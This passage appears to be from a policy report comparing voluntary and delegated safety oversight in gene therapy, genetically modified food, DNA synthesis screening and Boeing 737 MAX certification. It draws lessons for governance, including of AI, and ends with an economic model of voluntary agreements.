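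Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes serious breaches of the trial's rules. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly for him to qualify. Earlier volunteers had shown signs of liver damage that should have put the trial on hold, but the researchers did not promptly tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They were also slow to report that monkeys had died after getting a higher dose of a similar virus, and did not tell volunteers about the deaths.

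James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to sell his discoveries. He and his immediate family owned 30 per cent of it, and the university owned 3.2 per cent. Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson was due to receive shares worth about $13.5 million and the university about $1.4 million, although the shares later lost most of their value.

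The university had anticipated the conflict in 1995, when a committee asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. It let him keep his shares but took away his voting rights. The form that volunteers signed disclosed in one sentence that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful result, but not how large that interest was.

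Wilson said that money did not influence any clinical decision, and nothing in Steinbrook's account proves him wrong. In 2005 the university paid the government $517,496 to settle civil charges, and Wilson accepted limits on his work with human subjects until 2010. Neither admitted the allegations.

Gelsinger's death led to the discovery that researchers had failed to report most serious adverse events properly. Researchers at any institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to report such events to NIH immediately. After the two agencies reminded them of this, they sent in many old reports. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* gives a total of 691 serious adverse events, of which NIH had never seen 652. Researchers had properly reported only 39, or less than 6 per cent. The magazine Distillations writes that these deaths and illnesses went back seven years.

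The figures show how rarely researchers followed the rule, but not how many people gene therapy harmed. Many volunteers were already dying of cancer or other diseases, and it was often impossible to tell whether the treatment had made them worse.

Commercial secrecy probably explains part of the silence. The FDA had to keep much of what companies told it confidential, but NIH discussed reports in public, so rivals and investors could learn about a death reported to NIH. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) mentions an investigator who asked NIH to treat a patient's death as confidential. In NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a working group that reviewed the system recommended that nobody be allowed to claim such events as trade secrets.

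Confusion was probably another cause. NIH and the FDA had different rules about what to report and when, and the working group expected compliance to improve if the two agencies agreed on one set. NIH's advisory committee had also lost its power to approve new trials in 1997, and the group thought this had led researchers to believe that its advice no longer mattered. The totals don't separate researchers who owned shares from those who didn't, so they can't show how much of the failure to report was due to money.

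These failures happened even though reporting to NIH was a condition of funding and the trial also had to follow FDA regulations, which were fully binding. They therefore don't show that voluntary promises fail where laws succeed. The rules covered nearly everyone who mattered, but NIH relied on researchers to report their own bad news and had no routine way to notice when they didn't.

### Was it responsibility, strategy or luck?

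Cook-Deegan gives the most favourable account of the recombinant DNA story, calling it a "remarkable success" in which scientists spotted a possible danger early, paused, wrote rules and changed them as they learned more. Almost no violations are known from the 1970s, which supports his view.

Other writers think that scientists restrained themselves largely to keep control. Loke writes that a large motive for Asilomar was to keep outsiders from regulating the field. Scheffler cites the political scientist Herbert Gottweis, who argued that a system of ranked risks let people debate safety while biologists stayed in charge of it. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars who study science and society have long criticised Asilomar as insular.

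The critics have a good point about Asilomar's agenda, which dealt with accidents and infections. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had written to the participants demanding that the public take part in the decision. In *Dealing With Experts* it asked who would decide which human differences counted as genetic defects. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history published in the anniversary year, finds that many Americans saw the research as a step towards engineering people. But the Cambridge review board, which had no research to protect, also put these "philosophical issues" aside, so the reason may simply be that rules for laboratory safety are easier to write than rules for the future of humanity.

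The two accounts are compatible, because a scientist can sincerely fear an accident and also want to avoid a law. They differ more about who should have checked the scientists. NIH paid for the research and also wrote its safety rules, a milder form of the dual mandate. When Biogen applied to the city, Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who had served on the Cambridge board, warned that no federal rule restrained commercial use. He proposed that companies pay for state-certified consultants to check their sewage for escaped organisms, which would have let outsiders verify what the companies said.

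A third explanation is that the restraint faded because the feared hazards didn't appear. Cook-Deegan writes that the risks came to look more speculative while the power of the technique became more obvious. He suspects that scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. Scheffler told MIT he found it interesting "how quickly safety concerns about recombinant DNA evaporated". He also links the relaxation of federal rules to the Reagan administration's support for deregulation.

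This third explanation fits the record best, and it limits what the case can show about whether such restraint lasts. Scientists kept their promise while they thought the danger was real and the delay would last a few months. Companies arrived in large numbers as the fear was fading, so nobody had to choose between a large profit and a precaution that most experts still considered necessary.

Writers looking back in 2025 still disagreed about how much Asilomar achieved. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) describe its consequences as profound, like those of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect a month after the meeting. Scheffler argues that Asilomar did not settle whether genetic engineering was safe, and that towns and companies had to work out the rules for industry afterwards. Even admirers of the 1974 pause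 may doubt that scientists could repeat it. Loke quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in the early 2000s that a voluntary consensus would be "far harder to achieve today", because the field had grown and commercial pressure had intensified competition.

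## What happened where biotechnology safeguards stayed voluntary?

Scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had a product to sell. Two later safeguards also stayed voluntary, but they applied to companies with customers and competitors. American developers of genetically modified food could choose whether to consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new crop, and during the 1990s all of them apparently did. Companies that make DNA to order agreed in 2009 to screen their customers and the sequences they order. Companies that make up most of that market have signed up, but some sellers never joined, and companies that do screen now want governments to make screening compulsory.

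### Monsanto asks for rules

In late 1986 four executives of Monsanto, the leading company in agricultural biotechnology, visited Vice President George Bush at the White House and asked for federal regulation. Monsanto had no genetically modified food on sale yet. *Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times investigation by Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), reports that the executives expected government rules to reassure a nervous public. "We told him that we have to be regulated," recalled Leonard Guarraia, who was at the meeting.

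Monsanto had also been lobbying the agencies, and it wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate its field tests. William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, doubted that his agency should have any role. According to people at an early meeting, Monsanto's executives overcame his doubts only by raising the prospect of congressional hearings on crops that contain their own pesticides.

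In June 1986 the Reagan administration adopted the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among three existing agencies: the Department of Agriculture for crops in the field, the EPA for crops that make their own pesticide, and the FDA for food. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1999) cites reporting that Monsanto and its allies persuaded the administration to choose a framework that needed no new legislation. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual American method, in which officials adapt old statutes to a new technology, then add guidance and voluntary programmes.

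Old statutes can fit new technologies badly. In 1987 the EPA let a company test bacteria meant to protect plants from frost. The bacteria counted as a pesticide under the agency's guidelines, so the company had to treat frost as the pest. The rules also required scientists to wear protective suits while they sprayed strawberry and potato plants in California, and photographs of them alarmed people around the world.

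Monsanto executives' own explanation for wanting rules is more convincing here than Stigler's theory, which would suggest that the company wanted to keep out competitors. The executives were asking for rules years before there was a market to protect, and an internal strategy paper from October 1986 listed public and political opposition among the company's main problems.

### A voluntary step that every company took

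Monsanto changed its approach in the early 1990s, when a new management team decided that scientists had already answered the safety questions. On 26 May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced a policy that suited the company's new position. The FDA would treat genetically modified foods like any others, so developers would not need its approval before selling them. Consulting the agency and giving it safety information would be voluntary.

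Some of the FDA's scientists objected. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, called the claim that there were no worrying unintended effects "the industry's pet idea" and wrote that no data supported it. Gerald Guest, who directed the agency's veterinary centre, saw "ample scientific justification" for testing each new food and having the government review it before sale.

Henry Miller, who handled biotechnology at the FDA until 1994, told the newspaper that the agencies had done "exactly what big agribusiness has asked them to do". This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, since Monsanto clearly pushed for the change. It is harder to show that the change harmed the public. The scientists argued in their memos that the new foods might be riskier than ordinary ones, but did not establish that they were. The first Bush administration was also cutting regulation in many industries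 at the time. Several of the newspaper's sources were former Monsanto executives who had a reason to blame their successors, who had abandoned their cautious strategy.

In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring some of the information that developers had been giving it voluntarily. Even supporters expected little practical difference because, as Eichenwald and colleagues report, companies had already "universally submitted" the information. The FDA did not finalise the rule, and consultation stayed voluntary.

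Developers probably consulted the FDA because their customers could refuse the crop. Suppose a seed company has spent $50 million developing a new maize, a consultation would cost another $500,000, and skipping it carries a 1 in 20 chance that grain merchants or food manufacturers will find out and refuse to buy. The expected loss from skipping is $2.5 million, five times the cost of consulting. Once every competitor consults, skipping becomes even riskier, because buyers will suspect the one company that didn't of hiding something. The FDA could also still act against unsafe food already on sale, and a company that had never consulted would be in a weak position if something went wrong.

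Buyers used this kind of power. By early 2001 Frito-Lay and Gerber had said they would avoid certain genetically modified ingredients, and the grain companies Cargill and Archer Daniels Midland had asked farmers to keep modified crops separate.

But full participation did not give Monsanto the public trust it had wanted in 1986. Companies still decided which tests to run, and shoppers could not tell which foods contained modified ingredients, because the policy required no labels. Jeremy Rifkin, who had campaigned against biotechnology for more than a decade, said that if the FDA had required tests and labels, "it would have been more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition." He would probably have opposed the foods anyway. Still, he could tell small groups in more than 30 countries that the American government was letting companies regulate themselves, and that charge was hard to rebut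 even if every company was consulting the FDA.

### StarLink

StarLink was a genetically modified maize that regulators had approved for animal feed but not for human food. In 2000 it turned up in Kraft taco shells, which led to a large recall.

The company and its growers were responsible for keeping StarLink out of human food. This is difficult with maize, because one yellow kernel looks like another and many farms deliver to the same silo. Suppose 200 farmers each deliver one load to a silo, and 199 of them bring ordinary maize. The other doesn't know about the restriction and brings feed-only maize. Although 99.5 per cent of the farmers complied, feed-only maize is now mixed through the whole silo, and a mill that buys from it will spread that maize among many food manufacturers.

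Eichenwald and colleagues write that the recall "did grave harm to the idea that self-regulation was sufficient". This fairly describes public opinion, but StarLink did not test the FDA's voluntary consultations, because regulators had already considered whether people should eat this maize and had said no. Their binding ban failed because it depended on private companies and farmers to separate the crop at every step. Making the consultations compulsory would not have stopped the farmer in the example from delivering maize to the wrong silo.

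### Why it costs money to check an order for DNA

Biologists can order genes online from companies that make the DNA and ship it to them, a service called gene synthesis. In 2002, scientists used made-to-order DNA to create a working poliovirus, and one of them said they meant it as a warning about terrorism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how companies and officials responded.

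A company that screens orders compares each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. Software does most of this, but when it finds a possible match, an expert has to work out what the sequence is, who ordered it and whether they have a legitimate use for it. The company may then refuse the order and lose the sale.

The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall told the radio station KBIA that the cost of making genes keeps falling while screening costs are "kind of fixed". Suppose software flags 1 order in 100, and having an expert review each flagged order costs $300. Screening then costs an average of $3 an order, which is 1 per cent of the price of a $300 gene but 10 per cent if the price falls to $30. That 10 per cent could be the company's whole profit. A competitor that doesn't screen can charge $27 and make the same profit per sale. It also delivers sooner and doesn't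 turn customers away.

This pressure nearly led the companies to adopt weaker standards from the start. In 2009 a group of mostly German firms was completing a code that required experts to review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a cheaper alternative that relied on software alone. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was worse than what many companies were already doing, and by September its supporters had withdrawn it. In November the same two manufacturers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept the expert review.

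Government attention probably helped the stricter standard win. Federal officials had been working on guidance since 2007, and they published a draft eight days after the companies announced the consortium. Epstein and colleagues write that the industry acted partly to ensure that any federal requirements would be well-reasoned. Companies that wanted officials to trust them had a reason not to be seen choosing the weaker method.

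### How much of the market screens?

An independent check in 2006 found that many companies screened orders only sometimes or not at all. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, found that companies widely followed the federal guidance, although it was voluntary even for those that sold to government-funded laboratories.

The consortium has since grown from 5 companies to 36. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, puts their share of the global market at about 80 per cent. That figure doesn't measure how carefully each member screens. Some companies outside the consortium also screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

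An 80 per cent share of sales protects the public less than it seems to. Suppose the 36 members screen perfectly, while 64 small companies sell the remaining 20 per cent without screening. Four out of five ordinary orders would be checked, but a buyer with something to hide would look for a company that doesn't screen, and would have 64 to try. The share of companies that screen therefore matters as well as the share of sales. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening.

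Many of these companies are outside the United States. China has about 34 per cent of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Large Chinese companies such as BGI have joined the consortium, but Mehta and Hopkins found no national screening policy there.

### From voluntary guidance to pending laws

Supporters of voluntary guidelines thought they would be easier to update than regulations. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly. The industry's record partly supports this view, since the consortium revised its protocol in 2017 and 2020. But the government's record shows that guidance without legal force can still go out of date if nobody has to revise it. Officials promised in 2010 to review their guidance regularly, but they did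 not start a review until 2018, let it lapse, and finished a new version only in 2023.

In April 2024 the Biden administration announced a stronger policy that would require researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned start of the policy's first stage. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

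The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. The details are in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that wants Congress to go further:

- Laboratories with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must check customers, screen orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
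- NIST will test the screening tools and the suppliers, so the government no longer has to take a company's word that it screens.
- A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and may be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (roughly, "The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), quotes Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he also said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money for it.

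Like the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976, the new policy depends on federal grants, so it does not cover the estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens that has no federal funding. A supplier that sells to both universities and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems would be awkward, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to start. A future president could also withdraw the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

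Closing the gap would take a law, and neither the United States, the European Union nor the United Kingdom had passed one covering the whole market by late 2026:

| Place | Proposal or policy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Bills in both chambers of Congress to make screening compulsory for suppliers | Pending |
| European Union | Compulsory screening for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA, with fines of up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
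| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, published in October 2024 | Voluntary, with no penalties |

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January. The bill would order the Secretary of Commerce to write screening regulations. It has unusually broad support. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA makers' support is more informative than the AI companies', because the DNA makers would have to obey the law, while the AI companies would not bear most of the cost.

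### Why every developer consulted but some DNA sellers don't screen

Coverage differed mainly because of what customers wanted. Food manufacturers don't want to buy crops that might later frighten shoppers, so consulting the FDA helped developers sell their seed. A laboratory ordering a harmless gene gets nothing from screening except a possible delay, and the few customers who care most about screening want to avoid it. There were also far fewer developers of modified crops than there are sellers of DNA, so it was easier to notice if one skipped a step.

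Gaps in voluntary coverage also do more harm with DNA synthesis than with new foods. If one in ten food developers had skipped consulting the FDA, the agency would still have looked at the data on most new foods. But a dangerous customer can simply order from the one DNA company in ten that doesn't screen. StarLink corn posed a similar problem, because one careless delivery could contaminate a whole silo.

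Compliance was easier for the food companies too. A developer consulted once for each new crop, after years of expensive research, whereas a DNA company has to screen every order, and screening makes up a larger share of the price as genes get cheaper. A food company could also comply fully just by handing over whatever information it had, while the DNA companies promised to turn down paying customers.

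Outsiders could verify whether a seed developer had consulted the FDA, because companies sell seed openly and the FDA knew who had consulted it. They couldn't easily check the quality of the developer's tests. DNA orders, by contrast, are private, and customers want to keep them private because a sequence may be a trade secret. Publishing inspection results could also be dangerous, since a criminal could use a list of the companies that screen badly to choose where to order. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave some uncertainty about which companies might let an order through. The public therefore has to rely on an inspector who can see the results and penalise a company without naming it, and the voluntary system had nobody with that power.

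Neither case shows clearly how long companies keep a promise once it becomes expensive. Food developers had little to gain from skipping a consultation. The large DNA companies have a better record, having kept a common screening protocol since 2009 while prices fell, but they don't seem confident that this can continue. In Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of a company that makes synthetic DNA warns that when a seller has to choose between certain revenue and voluntary guidance, "someone will eventually decide that the money matters more."

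Gammack's company would benefit from a law that made its competitors pay for screening too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a law could also favour large companies over small ones. Free screening software reduces this danger, and two non-profit projects already offer it. But a small company would still have to pay someone to investigate the orders that the software flags.

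## What happens when a regulator lets the manufacturer do the checking?

DNA companies can still choose whether to screen their orders, but safety checks are mandatory for aircraft manufacturers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate approving an American airliner's design and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane, though the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. This delegated certification failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in five months, killing 346 people. Aviation's voluntary safety schemes, which place quite different demands on participants, have a better reputation.

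### Boeing's engineers, acting for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate tests and inspections to qualified private people, which it does mainly because it needs their expertise. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the plane's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which presents their findings, describes delegation as common practice among most of the world's aviation authorities, which use it to draw on a pool of experts.

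The FAA used to rely mainly on individual engineers at the manufacturers, whom it appointed as delegates and who answered to its own specialists. It now authorises a unit inside the company to do the checking, which puts a layer of company management between the delegates and the agency. Boeing pays and manages the people in its unit, although they are supposed to ignore its commercial goals when they act for the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that delegates be able to talk to FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action", which suggests that some could not.

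The FAA office that supervised Boeing had to oversee the delegates and do the checks the FAA had kept for itself. The reviewers concluded that the office may have had too few specialists for both jobs, and that some of its engineers had little experience with the MAX's key technology.

### A $200 million reason to avoid new training

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It fitted larger engines to the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines and their position made the plane less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

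Airlines wanted pilots who flew the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines that required Boeing to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the FAA's decision could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

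This put the delegates in a difficult position. Suppose a delegate learns something worrying about MCAS and thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that telling the FAA will lead it to require simulator training. The expected cost to Boeing of telling the FAA is at least $20 million on the Southwest contract alone. The delegate wouldn't pay any of that, but would still be working for the managers who did.

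### What the delegates knew

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions on which delegates knew about a problem and apparently did not tell the FAA:

- **November 2012.** A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four delegates knew about the test.
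- **June 2013.** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes warned that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan.
- **June 2016.** After a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor readings. Boeing colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the delegate did not pass them on.
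- **August 2017.** Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of its MAX planes. A delegate agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

The alert was part of the approved design, so Boeing broke a binding rule by delivering planes on which the alert didn't work. But no rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the 2012 test, and the committee accepts that some of the other omissions were also legal. The FAA had therefore delegated much of the checking without making sure it would learn of everything important the checkers found.

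The FAA also missed a major change to the software. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign. Either way, the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of what MCAS did.

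### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

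The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this kind of emergency, but it let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, Canada and the European Union had done so.

Boeing designed MCAS to act on a single sensor, although one of its delegates asked in 2015 whether this made the system vulnerable. The engineer in charge of the whole project told the committee that when he approved the redesign in 2016, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

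### Was the FAA captured, or just badly informed?

The international reviewers mainly blamed the FAA's lack of knowledge. The agency had delegated a high proportion of the approvals and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing's safety documents were fragmented, and the company had not updated all of them as the software changed. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on delegates. But they wrote that with proper oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety".

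The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was much harsher and blamed "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations, so the report can't be dismissed as one party's opinion.

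A whistleblower gave the committee Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegates. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. This is strong evidence that pressure was common, although it doesn't show how often delegates gave in. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff, 43 per cent thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 per cent doubted that anyone would deal with safety concerns.

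By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the MCAS decisions are only partly evidence of capture. Boeing controlled what the FAA knew, which is one of the usual ways an industry captures a regulator. But officials who don't know about a danger haven't chosen the industry's side over the public's. The committee has better evidence of capture in other decisions, where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. One of these decisions concerned lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

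Boeing also persuaded the FAA not to require a modern crew-alerting system, arguing that installing one would be impractical and expensive. The committee thinks this system might have made the warnings in both cockpits less confusing. The FAA could consider the request because it was approving the MAX as a modified 737, which does not have to meet every rule for a new design.

Experts consistently told a special committee set up by the Transportation Department that treating the MAX as a new design would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". The international reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified planes, but that the rule concentrates on the parts that change and can miss how those changes affect the whole plane. So even an honest delegate might have confirmed that the MAX met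 the rules without discovering that it was dangerous.

### The reform law and the missing bolts

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the FAA a say in who becomes a delegate, and forbids supervisors from interfering with delegates' work. Congress kept delegation but tried to make the delegates more independent.

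On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely and nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the plane without four bolts meant to hold the plug in place. The FAA grounded 171 planes for inspection and capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month until October 2025.

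The FAA then found hundreds of quality violations, dating from September 2023 to February 2024, at Boeing's factory and its fuselage supplier. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) (roughly, "Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for safety failures") describes one case in which a delegate had concluded that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards. A Boeing employee outside the delegates' unit pressed the delegate to approve it anyway so that the company could deliver it on schedule. This happened about three years after Congress passed the reform law.

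Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026, the legal maximum. The Southwest contract had put more than sixty times that amount at stake. Under an earlier settlement, Boeing paid $12 million from 2016 to resolve 13 enforcement cases, after making more than $80 billion in gross profit over the years in which most of the violations occurred. Penalties this small give a company little financial reason to obey a binding rule, although the FAA can do far more damage by grounding planes or limiting production.

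The missing bolts also show a weakness besides delegation. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and was issuing them itself when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines plane. A government inspector at the end of the production line could still miss a fault that workers had covered with an interior panel weeks earlier.

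### Boeing gets some of its authority back

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787. Boeing had lost that power for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The company and the agency would issue certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 Boeing regained the power for all newly built planes of both types. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had seen similar production quality whether Boeing or FAA inspectors issued the certificates. It also said the change would let its inspectors spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, where they might have noticed the missing bolts.

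Alternating weeks allowed an unusually good comparison, because Boeing and the FAA were checking planes from the same production lines. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing them, so the trial may not show how Boeing's delegates will behave when deliveries are late and nobody is paying special attention. The restored power also covers only finished planes. As Airways points out, it does not mean Boeing is again certifying the designs of the 737 MAX or 787, and the fault in MCAS was in its design. The Transportation Department's inspector general is examining how well the FAA supervises Boeing and other manufacturers, according to airliners.de's *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (roughly, "US transport department has FAA oversight of Boeing investigated").

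### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation's voluntary reporting schemes deal with a different problem, that people who make mistakes have a reason to hide them. American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report a mistake confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lesson. The FAA will usually not penalize people for unintentional violations they report promptly. This immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

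Suppose a confusing chart causes one flight in 10,000 to descend too early, and one in 1,000 of those early descents ends in a crash. Over ten million flights, about 1,000 will descend too early and one will crash. Even if only 5 per cent of the crews report their early descents, the scheme will collect 50 reports for every crash, and someone may correct the chart before anybody dies.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team works on a larger scale, with members that include airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA. They study accidents and near misses together, agree on which hazards matter most, and voluntarily adopt safety measures, often sooner than the FAA could write a rule.

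Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, call industry groups key to better safety in aviation. Supporters of the joint team usually point to how much safer American flying became after it started work. In 2019 the chair of the international review wrote that only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years, but he credited much of the safety of modern airliners to the FAA's certification process. As with INPO, the effect of the voluntary work is hard to separate from other causes, because aircraft, training and regulations all improved over the same period. The number of confidential reports can't show whether the voluntary work made flying safer either, because it may rise when people become more willing to report, even if flying is no more dangerous.

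Even so, there are clear reasons why these voluntary reporting schemes would work better than delegated certification did on the MAX. A pilot who reports a mistake usually costs her airline very little and protects herself from punishment. That protection matters only because the FAA could otherwise fine her or suspend her licence, so the voluntary scheme depends on the binding rule. If she says nothing, the other inspections, licences and safety checks still apply. But a delegate's silence may remove the only independent check on a design, just when an honest answer could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

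### Can the FAA manage without the company's experts?

Defenders of delegation reply, probably correctly, that no regulator can match a manufacturer's knowledge of its own plane. The FAA had very few experts on how people interact with machines, which was central to both crashes. A government that tried to hire enough engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work would have to compete with Boeing for them.

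But Boeing had the necessary expertise on the MAX. Its delegates had noticed the main problems with MCAS long before either crash, but they raised them with colleagues who wanted to finish the plane, not with the FAA. The need for expertise is a good argument for using the company's engineers, but not for letting the company manage them or control what they tell the regulator. External AI auditors could face the same problem if the companies they audit choose and pay them.

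The FAA also needs enough experts of its own to know which decisions it should not delegate. The international reviewers recommended that it have enough experienced engineers to make a decision itself whenever it thinks it should. It has the strongest reason to do so when the company would lose a lot of money from an unfavorable decision, as with simulator training.

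## When do voluntary programmes change what companies do?

Aircraft manufacturers and DNA companies can lose money by being careful, so whether they take care depends partly on what they expect to happen if they don't. Economists have derived two conditions from this idea, one for making a promise and one for keeping it. Researchers have also compared companies that joined voluntary programmes with similar companies that stayed out. The most detailed evidence comes from the American chemical industry, where a programme without penalties did not measurably reduce pollution but may have prevented accidents.

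### When is a promise worth making?

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), both by the economists Segerson and Miceli, study agreements that polluters join because they fear a law.

Let V be the cost of a voluntary commitment, M the cost of complying with a law, and p the probability that legislators will pass the law if companies do nothing. A company that volunteers pays V. A company that waits pays M if the law passes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages p × M. If the company only wants to avoid the law, and volunteering would remove the threat, it will volunteer only if:

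V ≤ p × M

Suppose a law would cost a company $10 million. If the law has a 50 per cent chance of passing, the company will spend up to $5 million on a voluntary commitment to prevent it. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the company will spend no more than $1 million. A commitment that costs $3 million is therefore worth making only in the first case, even though the pollution is equally harmful in both.

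The condition also suggests that the promise will usually be weaker than the law. Voluntary agreements can be cheaper because each company chooses its own methods. Suppose this cuts the cost of the clean-up the law would require from $10 million to $8 million. The company would volunteer for all of it only if the law had at least an 80 per cent chance of passing. At 50 per cent, it would offer only $5 million worth of clean-up. A regulator might reasonably accept that offer, since the first cuts in pollution are often the cheapest and the law might never pass.

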